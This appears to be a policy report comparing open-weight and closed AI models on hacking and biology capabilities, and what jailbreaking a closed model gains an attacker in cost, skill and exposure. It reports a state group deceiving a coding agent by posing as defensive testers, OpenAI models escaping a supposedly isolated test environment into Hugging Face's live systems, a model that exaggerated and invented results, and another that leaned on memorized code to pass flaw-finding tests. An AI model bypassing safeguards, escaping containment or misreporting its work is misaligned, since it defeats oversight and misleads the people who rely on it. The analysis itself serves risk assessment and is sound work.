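On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American closed models. A skilled intruder could take over from step 17 and might not need a closed model, but a novice would be stuck there.

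In April, Mythos Preview became the first model, open or closed, to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it after a lag of less than four months, but in only one of ten attempts. By then, the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. An open model can therefore match a closed model's first success well before it matches its reliability.

Woodward and Rogoyski caution that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error, because the two institutes calculated it only from ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern exploits for one piece of software.

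### How much of the July gap GLM-5.3 closed

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a warning that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), all of the model's gains came from further training of the base model it shares with GLM-5.2. If so, Z.AI made a large improvement in two months without training a new base model, which is the most expensive stage.

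Z.AI reports ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. By those figures, GLM-5.3 closed about half of the 46-point gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos 5. It closed about nine tenths of the gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview, which CAISI scored at 57.2%. Both fractions are rough because they combine scores from different testers. Mythos 5 is the better comparison for someone considering a jailbreak, since the public Fable 5 has the same underlying model.

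In a separate exploit-building test, GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, according to Z.AI figures reported by Baptista and Chen. Tripling the time also helped Mythos 5 more, raising its total by 36% compared with 24% for GLM-5.3.

There seems to be no gap left on another benchmark, CyberGym, which tests how well models can find known security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, higher than Fable 5. But CyberGym barely separates today's models. In Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, all eight scores fall between 77.2% and 84.5%, while the ExploitBench scores range from 24.4% to 78.0%.

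noze also argues that CyberGym doesn't measure the discovery of new flaws. The paper that introduced the benchmark reports 759 crashes, of which only nine turned out to be previously unknown flaws after people had checked them by hand. That is one in 84. An attacker who used an open model to look for new flaws might still have to do a lot of this checking.

Z.AI has an interest in reporting high scores, but other testers also found a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its 17 September assessment. In line with Z.AI's own scores, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

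Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic might want to stress the danger of its rival's model, but the similar results are consistent with the two models' similar ExploitBench scores.

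Both success rates are far below the 20 in 41 that leading closed models achieved in July, so Anthropic's test was probably harder or counted successes more strictly. The comparison between the two models is more informative than either rate. It suggests that an open model reached Mythos Preview's level of skill at building exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

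GLM-5.3 made less progress on long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios from Irregular that drew on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated its work across several machines. It also wrote its own tools for extracting data and repaired them when they broke. The model refused none of the tasks.

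AsiaOne reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. Irregular had seen closed models follow the same progression, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so open models began it about eight months later. This lag is approximate, since GLM-5.3 may have done better than GPT-5.2, but it fits AISI's finding that open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

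Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of how well models find flaws. It planted flaws in published open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model relied partly on code it had memorized in training. Comparing the altered code with the original can reveal a planted flaw, but not a real undiscovered one, which would be in both versions. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily distort the gap between them.

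Barry's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind, based on an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them for exploit-building. The comparison with Mythos Preview implies a gap of five months. The estimates differ perhaps partly because the five-month count ends when Z.AI published the weights, around the end of August, while Barry's runs to October. By then, Mythos Preview was six months old, and GLM-5.3 was still the best open model on the index.

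In July, the strongest reason to jailbreak a closed model was that no open model could complete a difficult exploit. GLM-5.3 removed that reason, but attackers may still prefer a closed model for difficult exploits because it succeeds more often and works faster.

### Zero Energy and the newest closed models

While GLM-5.3 was catching up with the closed models of April, closed models were improving too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest range the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route through it, so the models had to find their own.

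GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the leading closed models in September, failed every time.

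The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra could find its way through a network that nobody had designed to be beaten, which is closer to what an attacker faces. They don't show that it could break into a well-defended company unnoticed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

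AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct result for an open model. GLM-5.3 is unlikely to be able to solve it, because Sol failed completely and GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models in October. All the cyber tests of open models described here are older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the best open model on general ability, so they may understate what attackers can do with open models.

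For an attacker trying to break into a network like Zero Energy, the closed model's residual capability accounts for almost all the value of breaking in. But AISI tested the models after switching off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Someone using the public version would have to keep getting past its safeguards for that whole time.

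Closed models may also have pulled ahead in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to recent findings about cryptographic weaknesses. They had informed the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders can't judge how serious these findings are, or whether an open model could reproduce them. Restricting the findings doesn't remove the ability that produced them, so if a public model shares that ability, a jailbreaker might be able to rediscover a weakness without seeing the original work. The two companies seem to take that possibility seriously, since they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

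### What real attacks add

Simulations can't show conclusively how useful a model is to an attacker, and there is little public evidence from real attacks. The best-documented case involved a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got around the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and sorting stolen data.

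Few of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the model's work because it exaggerated and invented results. Still, a well-resourced group found it worthwhile to deceive a closed model when it could have run an open one privately. This may be partly because open models were then 6 to 10 months behind on AISI's cyber tests, but the group may also have chosen the agent simply for convenience.

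A second incident shows what closed models with reduced safeguards can do outside simulated networks. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models obtained credentials and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor isolation of the models rather than any intention by the models. The incident is still evidence that success in simulated networks can carry over to real ones.

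By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst fears, but a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack. Anthropic also discovered the 2025 campaign on its own service, which no provider could do for private copies of GLM-5.3.

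Ordinary crime may not need the best model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so private AI agents that help with many tasks could transform it. Saxe gives the example of a criminal who supervises a team of agents as they break into networks and spread through them. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already good enough in June, even though it was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

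The attacks seen so far give this argument some support. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. An attacker who can get in that way doesn't need a difficult browser exploit. But Saxe is describing what criminals could do, and GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones by itself, so criminals using it would have had to supply a good deal of skill.

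### Which tasks still call for a closed model

In the table below, "sufficient" means a jailbroken closed model would add little. "Sometimes sufficient" means an open model has done the task, but closed models do it more reliably or success depends heavily on the target. "Closed only" means no open model had done the task in a published test by the date shown.

| Task | Open model | Date | Evidence |
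|---|---|---|---|
| Short skill tasks that closed models could do in February 2026 | Sufficient | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty (AISI) |
| Finding flaws that are already known | Sufficient | August 2026 | GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Fable 5 (Axios) |
| Taking full control through a known flaw in V8 | Closed only | July 2026 | Kimi K3 succeeded on 0 of 41 flaws, leading closed models on 20 (UK AISI and CAISI) |
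| Building complete exploits | Sometimes sufficient | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco) |
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | Sometimes sufficient | July 2026 | Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, the best closed model in 7 (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| Multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents | Sometimes sufficient | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once (Pogorelec) |
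| Taking over a better-protected network with no planted route | Closed only | December 2026 | Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run; AISI reported no open-model attempts (AISI) |
| Finding new weaknesses in cryptography | Closed only | December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their findings, so outsiders can't compare open models |

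## The gap in biology and chemistry

When a hacking test produces an exploit, testers can run it to see whether it works, but biology tests nearly always produce written answers, and nobody can responsibly test whether the most dangerous ones would work. Researchers therefore know less about how far open models trail closed ones in biology than in hacking, and even less about the gap in chemistry.

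### Why this gap is harder to measure

Companies keep many of the details private. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that, apart from well-known public tests, most descriptions gave too little detail to show what a test had measured. In one trial, Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people had scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether scores could exceed 100%.

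Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this risk explains everything the companies left out. Developers of open models may not have run the tests at all. As of June 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not said whether they tested their models for biological risk. A year later, UK AISI and CAISI focused their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on cyber.

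Public tests have a different problem, which is that they become too easy as models improve. By mid-2025, two of the three most common biological risk tests could no longer separate the best models, because they all scored near the top. CAISI had the same problem in July 2026 with a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above the closed model Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, though Opus 4.8 scored far higher at building exploits. The open model may know as much science as the closed one, or the questions may be too easy to show the difference. High scores on such tests are therefore hard to interpret, although a low score is still reassuring.

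Even a test that separated the models perfectly would leave out much of what an attacker needs. A biological attack also takes materials, equipment and skills learned through practice. For this reason, some experts doubt that AI models add much danger, and Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests barely addressed these requirements. But they also caution against relying on this argument. Virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

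### Scores on SecureBio's tests

The most informative public results come from SecureBio, the non-profit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and leaves out openly hazardous material.

The questions are hard enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on those in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The best model in April 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with its biological filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

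That was the highest score SecureBio had recorded for any model, so no open model it had tested had reached 52.0% by April 2026. Closed models also led on SecureBio's three other question-and-answer tests, where the only models that beat GPT-5.5 were closed too.

It is harder to say by how many months. SecureBio updates its scores on a public dashboard, but the dated comparisons that researchers have written up give only rough estimates:

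- In OpenAI's worst-case study, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on tests that SecureBio helped run. Since o3 came out in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, that is a lag of just under four months.
- SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also puts closed models about four months ahead, though this may describe general capability rather than biology.
- CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
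- SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web.

A lag of four to six months would fit all of these comparisons. But they all predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only the gpt-oss and SaferAI comparisons clearly measured biology.

Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. Opus 4, a model from May 2025, outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions and its score counts only the ones it answered. Those may have been easier than the rest.

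### What four months are worth

A lag of a few months makes little difference on the virology test. The best closed score rose by 8.2 percentage points between April 2025 and April 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, an open model four months behind would score less than 3 points lower. On ExploitBench, the best closed score rose by about 21 points from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5, whose public version came out in June. Different testers produced those two scores, but the difference between the gains on the two tests is large enough that some error wouldn't change the comparison.

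Jailbreaking a closed model can erase its lead over an open model if that lead is as small as 3 points. The 7.7% average loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured in a jailbroken Opus 4.6 would lower a score of 52.0% to 48.0%, and the leading models took almost six months to improve by that much. An attacker might therefore get slightly better answers from an open model that is five months behind and has had its safeguards removed than from a jailbroken closed model.

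This estimate combines results from different models and tests, and it assumes that removing the open model's safeguards doesn't reduce its performance. Skilled attackers would also lose less accuracy by jailbreaking. The automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced accuracy by only about 2%, or a month and a half of progress. Skilled attackers could still gain a point or two on the virology test by jailbreaking the closed model instead of using the open one.

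In cyber, open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, so the gap in biology may also be wider on longer tasks. SecureBio also has models carry out tasks on a computer, including a protein-design project with specialist software, but GPT-5.5 refused so many steps of that project that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

### Which models will answer

A model's knowledge is no use to someone it refuses to help, and open and closed models differ much more in their willingness to help than in their test scores. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures this willingness with 542 prompts, all handwritten by experts with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, of which 249 concern the most dangerous topics and 149 concern research that vetted scientists may need. The other 144 are harmless, though some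 are borderline, and models should always answer them.

SecureBio put these prompts to 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and every open-weight model refused less than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and every model answered at least 75% of them. Developers of open models could therefore make them refuse many more of the dangerous requests without making them much less useful to biologists.

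At least one has since done so. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model from November, refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate among the 13 models compared. It would still have answered about 140 of the 398. Its refusals may deter someone who asks only once, but an attacker can look for a copy with the refusals removed or choose a more permissive model. Reflection AI describes Beam's performance as competitive with that of GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

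CAISI found GLM-5.2 more cautious than the other Chinese models it tested, but GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured only whether and how fully a model answered, and BioTIER doesn't grade the quality of answers either. A model that gave long, confident and wrong answers would look more dangerous on these tests than it is.

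Closed models refuse less reliably than their best scores suggest. On one multi-step task, the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused at least part of the work in 23% of attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio's testers could sometimes weaken its refusals by making a request sound harmless. Developers also change safeguards without releasing a new model. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious.

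Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker could also take each question to whichever model will answer it. The attacker would then need a jailbreak only for questions that every open model and every less cautious closed model either refuses or gets wrong.

### Novices at a computer

Better answers are dangerous only if people can use them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how well novices did with AI models and with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background spent two months on written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, typically did one long computer task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

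With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high, after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

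AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers suspect this is because they gave both groups the scientific paper the task depended on. If so, AI helps novices partly by leading them to the right source, and helps less when they already have it. But the result is uncertain, because some of the models refused to help with this task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

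The novices also didn't make full use of the models' abilities. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. A better sense of when to trust the model they had might have helped them more than a more capable one.

The main models in the study were closed ones from the first half of 2025, including o3, which the altered gpt-oss roughly matched. A novice with a stripped open model can therefore probably get at least as much help with these tasks today as the participants did. The participants rarely seemed to need a jailbreak, since 89.6% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some closed models have since become much stricter.

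### Novices in a laboratory

Results from real laboratories are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI models, while others had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided whether participants succeeded. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

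AI produced no statistically significant improvement overall. It made novices an estimated 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times (about a quarter less successful) to 2.62 times. AI showed signs of helping with some tasks and with partial progress.

So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose each group had 76 people and 5% of those without AI finished, which is about four people. If AI doubled that rate, about eight would finish in the other group, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

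The trial also used models from mid-2025. A newer model might detect mistakes that an older one missed, or give clearer explanations of a technique. A determined attacker could practise for much longer than the participants did. On the other hand, anyone who works in a laboratory that researchers have already equipped doesn't have to acquire the equipment and materials.

### What the lag means if older models help, or none do

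These trials affect how much a lag matters. The table uses invented figures for an attacker's chance of completing some biological task.

| How much the models help | Without AI | With an open model | With a jailbroken closed model | Added by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models already give most of the help | 5% | 17% | 18% | 1 point |
| No model helps much | 5% | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
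| Only the newest models help much | 5% | 6% | 18% | 12 points |

Closed models' lead over open ones is valuable to an attacker only if the newest models can do something important that older ones can't. If older models already give most of the dangerous help, an attacker can get that help from open models. If no model helps much, an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a closed one.

The computer-based results look most like the first row. The laboratory trial fits the second row, but its range of plausible effects is too wide to rule out the first. Neither study compared an older model with a newer one, so neither can show whether the third row describes the models of late 2026.

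Developers' risk ratings give some reason to think open models have already reached a worrying level. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology by August 2025, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. If GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as it is overall, an open model has passed the point at which OpenAI adds extra safeguards.

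But that point is partly a precaution. Anthropic first applied stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Companies also set different thresholds. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic considers it plausible that Opus 4.8 could help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, while Google puts Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for biological and similar threats.

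Experts are the most likely to benefit from the newest models because they already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. SecureBio's biologists asked a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 to plan experiments for a given aim and set of samples, and its plan largely matched a real, unpublished study. They concluded that such models could help experts with sophisticated planning. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on a dangerous planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable.

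Both results show how a strong closed model can help an expert, but not how much of that help an open model could provide. Anthropic believes Opus 4.8 remains below the company's threshold for helping experts develop new kinds of biological weapons. A trial that gave some experts the best open model and others the best closed model, both without safeguards, would be the most direct test of whether experts gain anything from jailbreaking a closed model. No such trial appears to be public.

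### Chemistry

There is much less evidence about chemistry, which companies often assess together with biology. OpenAI, for example, gives GPT-5.5 a single "High" rating for both, which doesn't show whether the model would be as useful to a chemical attacker as to a biological one.

The common multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge includes 408 chemistry questions, but Ho and Berg found that it had become largely too easy for models by mid-2025. CAISI's general science tests include chemistry, and GLM-5.2 came close to the closed models on them. On a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's lead was within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview's was close to that margin. None of these tests measures how well the models would help someone make a chemical weapon.

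Willingness is also poorly measured for chemistry. BioTIER covers only biology, though SecureBio plans to extend it to chemistry. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered cyber and biology. FAR.AI's tests of stripped models included questions about chemical weapons, but the models were older and the researchers didn't grade the answers.

People planning a chemical attack also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so good answers from a model may not help a novice much. But the laboratory trial tested work with viruses, and its results may not carry over to chemistry. Without comparable trials in chemistry, a specific figure for the lag there would be a guess.

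### Substitution in biology and in cyber

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to seven months between closed models and open-weight ones. In cyber, that lag can be the difference between a model that finishes an exploit and one that can't, so a hacker may still have good reason to jailbreak a closed model.

In biology, an open model is probably already a good substitute for a closed one when a novice wants written explanations or help with a problem on a computer. The closed model's answers are at most slightly better, and the novice may not be able to use the difference. For laboratory work, the evidence doesn't yet show that either kind of model helps a novice much. Experts have the strongest reason to jailbreak a closed model, but nobody has measured how much they would gain.

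In biology, people also have fewer chances than in hacking to make up for a weaker model by trying again. Someone following bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks of work and scarce materials before discovering the mistake, and may never find out which step was wrong. So a closed model that is only slightly more reliable than an open one could be worth jailbreaking, even if their test scores are nearly the same.

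## What each route costs an attacker in money, skill and exposure

Whether a slightly more reliable closed model is worth jailbreaking depends on how much money, skill and exposure the jailbreak involves compared with using an open-weight model. Exposure is the chance that someone notices what the attacker is doing and acts on it. Using an open-weight model can be cheap or private, but often not both.

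### Price per run and price per success

Open-weight models usually cost less to run. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI calculated the cost of a run in which a model uses 100 million tokens to attack a simulated network, and the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | Long run, closed | Long run, open | Solved task, closed | Solved task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
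| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

On the tasks each open model always solved, GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than its closed counterpart and V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper. An attacker with such a task has no reason to jailbreak a closed model. The figures leave out the tasks where the open model sometimes fails, which are the ones that might justify a jailbreak.

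For those tasks, the attacker needs to know the price per success, which is the price of a run divided by its chance of working. Suppose a run with an open model costs $46 and works one time in ten, while a run with a closed one costs $85 and works seven times in ten. A success then costs $460 with the open model and about $121 with the closed one. This is only an illustration, because the success rates are those of Kimi K3 and the best closed model on AISI's company network, while the prices belong to other models.

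At these prices, the open model is cheaper per success only if it succeeds more than 54% as often as the closed one. At V4-Pro's price of $1.19, that threshold falls to 1.4%. But V4-Pro got less far through the network than the older Sonnet 4.5, and if it stalls at the same step every time, more runs won't help.

The $121 also depends on the jailbreak always holding. If it held through only a quarter of the runs, the price per success would rise to about $486, slightly more than the open model's. The true figure would be lower, since a run that the safeguards stop early uses fewer tokens. An attacker also has to find the jailbreak. If that takes $2,000 worth of somebody's time and the jailbreak always holds, it adds $100 to each of 20 successes, and the closed model is still cheaper. If the developer fixes the weakness after four successes, it adds $500 to each, which makes the open model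 cheaper.

Epoch AI's researchers gave an open model, GLM-5.3, the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 of computing each. According to Linux.org.ru's *GLM-5.3*, it did this for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000.

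The price per success was $1,000 for one browser and is unknown for the other. Averaged over both, the six successes cost about $17,700 each. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, complains that cyber benchmarks leave out costs, and suspects that even a five-figure bill might deter attackers.

Closed models may do this kind of work more cheaply. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, one person working alone could turn a month of security patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. That could be much less than $1,000 per exploit, and it is faster than 12 to 48 hours. However, the two studies set different tasks, and Epoch AI's required the model to get through several layers of browser protection.

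All these prices will soon be out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the price of attacks falls as fast, one that costs $1,000 today will cost between $100 and $200 in a year. As both routes get cheaper, the choice between them will depend less on money and more on skill and exposure.

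### Owning a machine, renting one, or paying a host

AISI based its costs on the prices that the models' developers advertise for their own services, but it tested the open models through other providers and warns that real costs may vary. An attacker who pays Z.AI's price of $46 for a GLM-5.2 run is using Z.AI's service, so Z.AI can see the requests and the model still has its refusal training. To keep the requests private and use a model with that training removed, the attacker needs a machine to run it on.

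The machine has to hold the whole model in memory. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1,500 gigabytes (GB) at the usual two bytes each. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which somewhat reduces its quality. The German technology site KIberblick gives the sizes of several quantized versions in *GLM-5.3*. The last column below shows how many top-end gaming graphics cards, with 32 GB of memory each, it would take just to hold each version.

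| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | Gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1,508 GB | 48 |
| About half size | 801 GB | 26 |
| About a third | 467 GB | 15 |
| Smallest, with a clear loss of quality | 217 GB | 7 |

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 5,600 GB at two bytes each and 1,400 GB at half a byte.

A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory would be simpler than a stack of gaming cards. KIberblick points to one, sold for a little over €10,000, that could just about load the 467 GB version. The same money would buy more than 200 long runs of GLM-5.2 at the price AISI used, so owning the machine makes sense only for a heavy user or one who values privacy.

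A desktop may also be slow. Z.AI assumed in its exploit tests that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second. If a desktop ran the model at a tenth of that speed, and generating tokens took up nearly all the time, the Firefox attacks would have taken 5 to 20 days instead of 12 to 48 hours. Mozilla released six versions in under six weeks, so some of those attacks would have been ready only after many users had updated.

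KIberblick concludes that hardware is what really limits who can use GLM-5.3, which it considers practical for hosting companies and firms with their own computing clusters. Hardware is less of a barrier for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model of 320 billion parameters that Z.AI released at about the same time. The personal blog jyn.dev argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night. However, results for GLM-5.3 may not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, because they are different models.

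Attackers who don't want to buy hardware can rent a powerful machine by the hour and load any copy of the model onto it, including a stripped one. They can also pay a third-party host that already runs the model and charges by the token, much as closed developers do. Some hosts add their own filters, but GLM-5.3's licence, at least, does little to require them. According to KIberblick, the licence requires a safety review by Z.AI only for hosting businesses whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is more than $10 billion.

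In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts a longer wait, with a single 32 GB card running a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so that means December 2027 at the earliest, about 22 months after the release of the closed model it matched on AISI's short tasks. This is one practitioner's guess, while Epoch AI's figure was a measurement, so comparing them doesn't show that consumer hardware is falling behind. But anyone who wants the cyber abilities of today's best open models on a home computer will probably have to wait or spend well over $2,500.

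### What an attacker has to know

Running a model takes the least skill. Someone using a host needs only an account. Someone using their own machine or a rented one has to set up the software, but others have done much of the work. GLM-5.3's model card lists several free programs that can run it and 37 quantized versions that people have made and shared.

Modifying a model takes more skill, but few attackers need to do it themselves, because other people have already shared thousands of copies with the safeguards removed. These copies usually lose little capability. Some models may not need modifying at all. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that within about a week of its predecessor's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy that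 model was to jailbreak.

The third skill is building the software around the model, often called scaffolding. A model by itself only produces text, so a long attack requires software that runs the model's commands, returns the results, tracks progress and divides the work among several copies of the model. Both routes require this skill, and it may matter more than the attacker's knowledge of hacking.

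*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The attackers' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring attacker used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used at least as many. That attacker stood out for using scaffolding that let the model string the techniques together by itself.

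The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to classify their activity. It also designed the score. People skilled enough to avoid detection, or to run their own models, wouldn't be among them.

Scaffolding is also getting easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes publicly available attack frameworks that reproduce much of what well-resourced groups once had to build, and at least two of the groups in that report used them. Closed developers have an advantage because they sell polished agents that already work well with their models. The advantage isn't large, since Z.AI could run many of its GLM-5.3 tests in agent software that another company had made for its own closed models.

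An attacker can now get the model, the modification and much of the scaffolding from other people, but good judgement is harder to get that way. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware seen in real use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their ambitions.

### Who can see what the attacker is doing

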